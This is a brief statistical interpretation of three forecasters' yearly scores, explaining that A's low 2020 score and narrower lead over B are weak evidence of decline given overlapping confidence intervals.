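All three forecasters scored lowest in 2020, when firms entered the fewest new classes, so A's fall that year is weak evidence that A got worse. The interval for A's lead over B in 2020 includes 0, but it also overlaps the intervals for 2018, 2019 and 2022. The figures therefore don't show that the lead was really smaller in 2020 than in those years.
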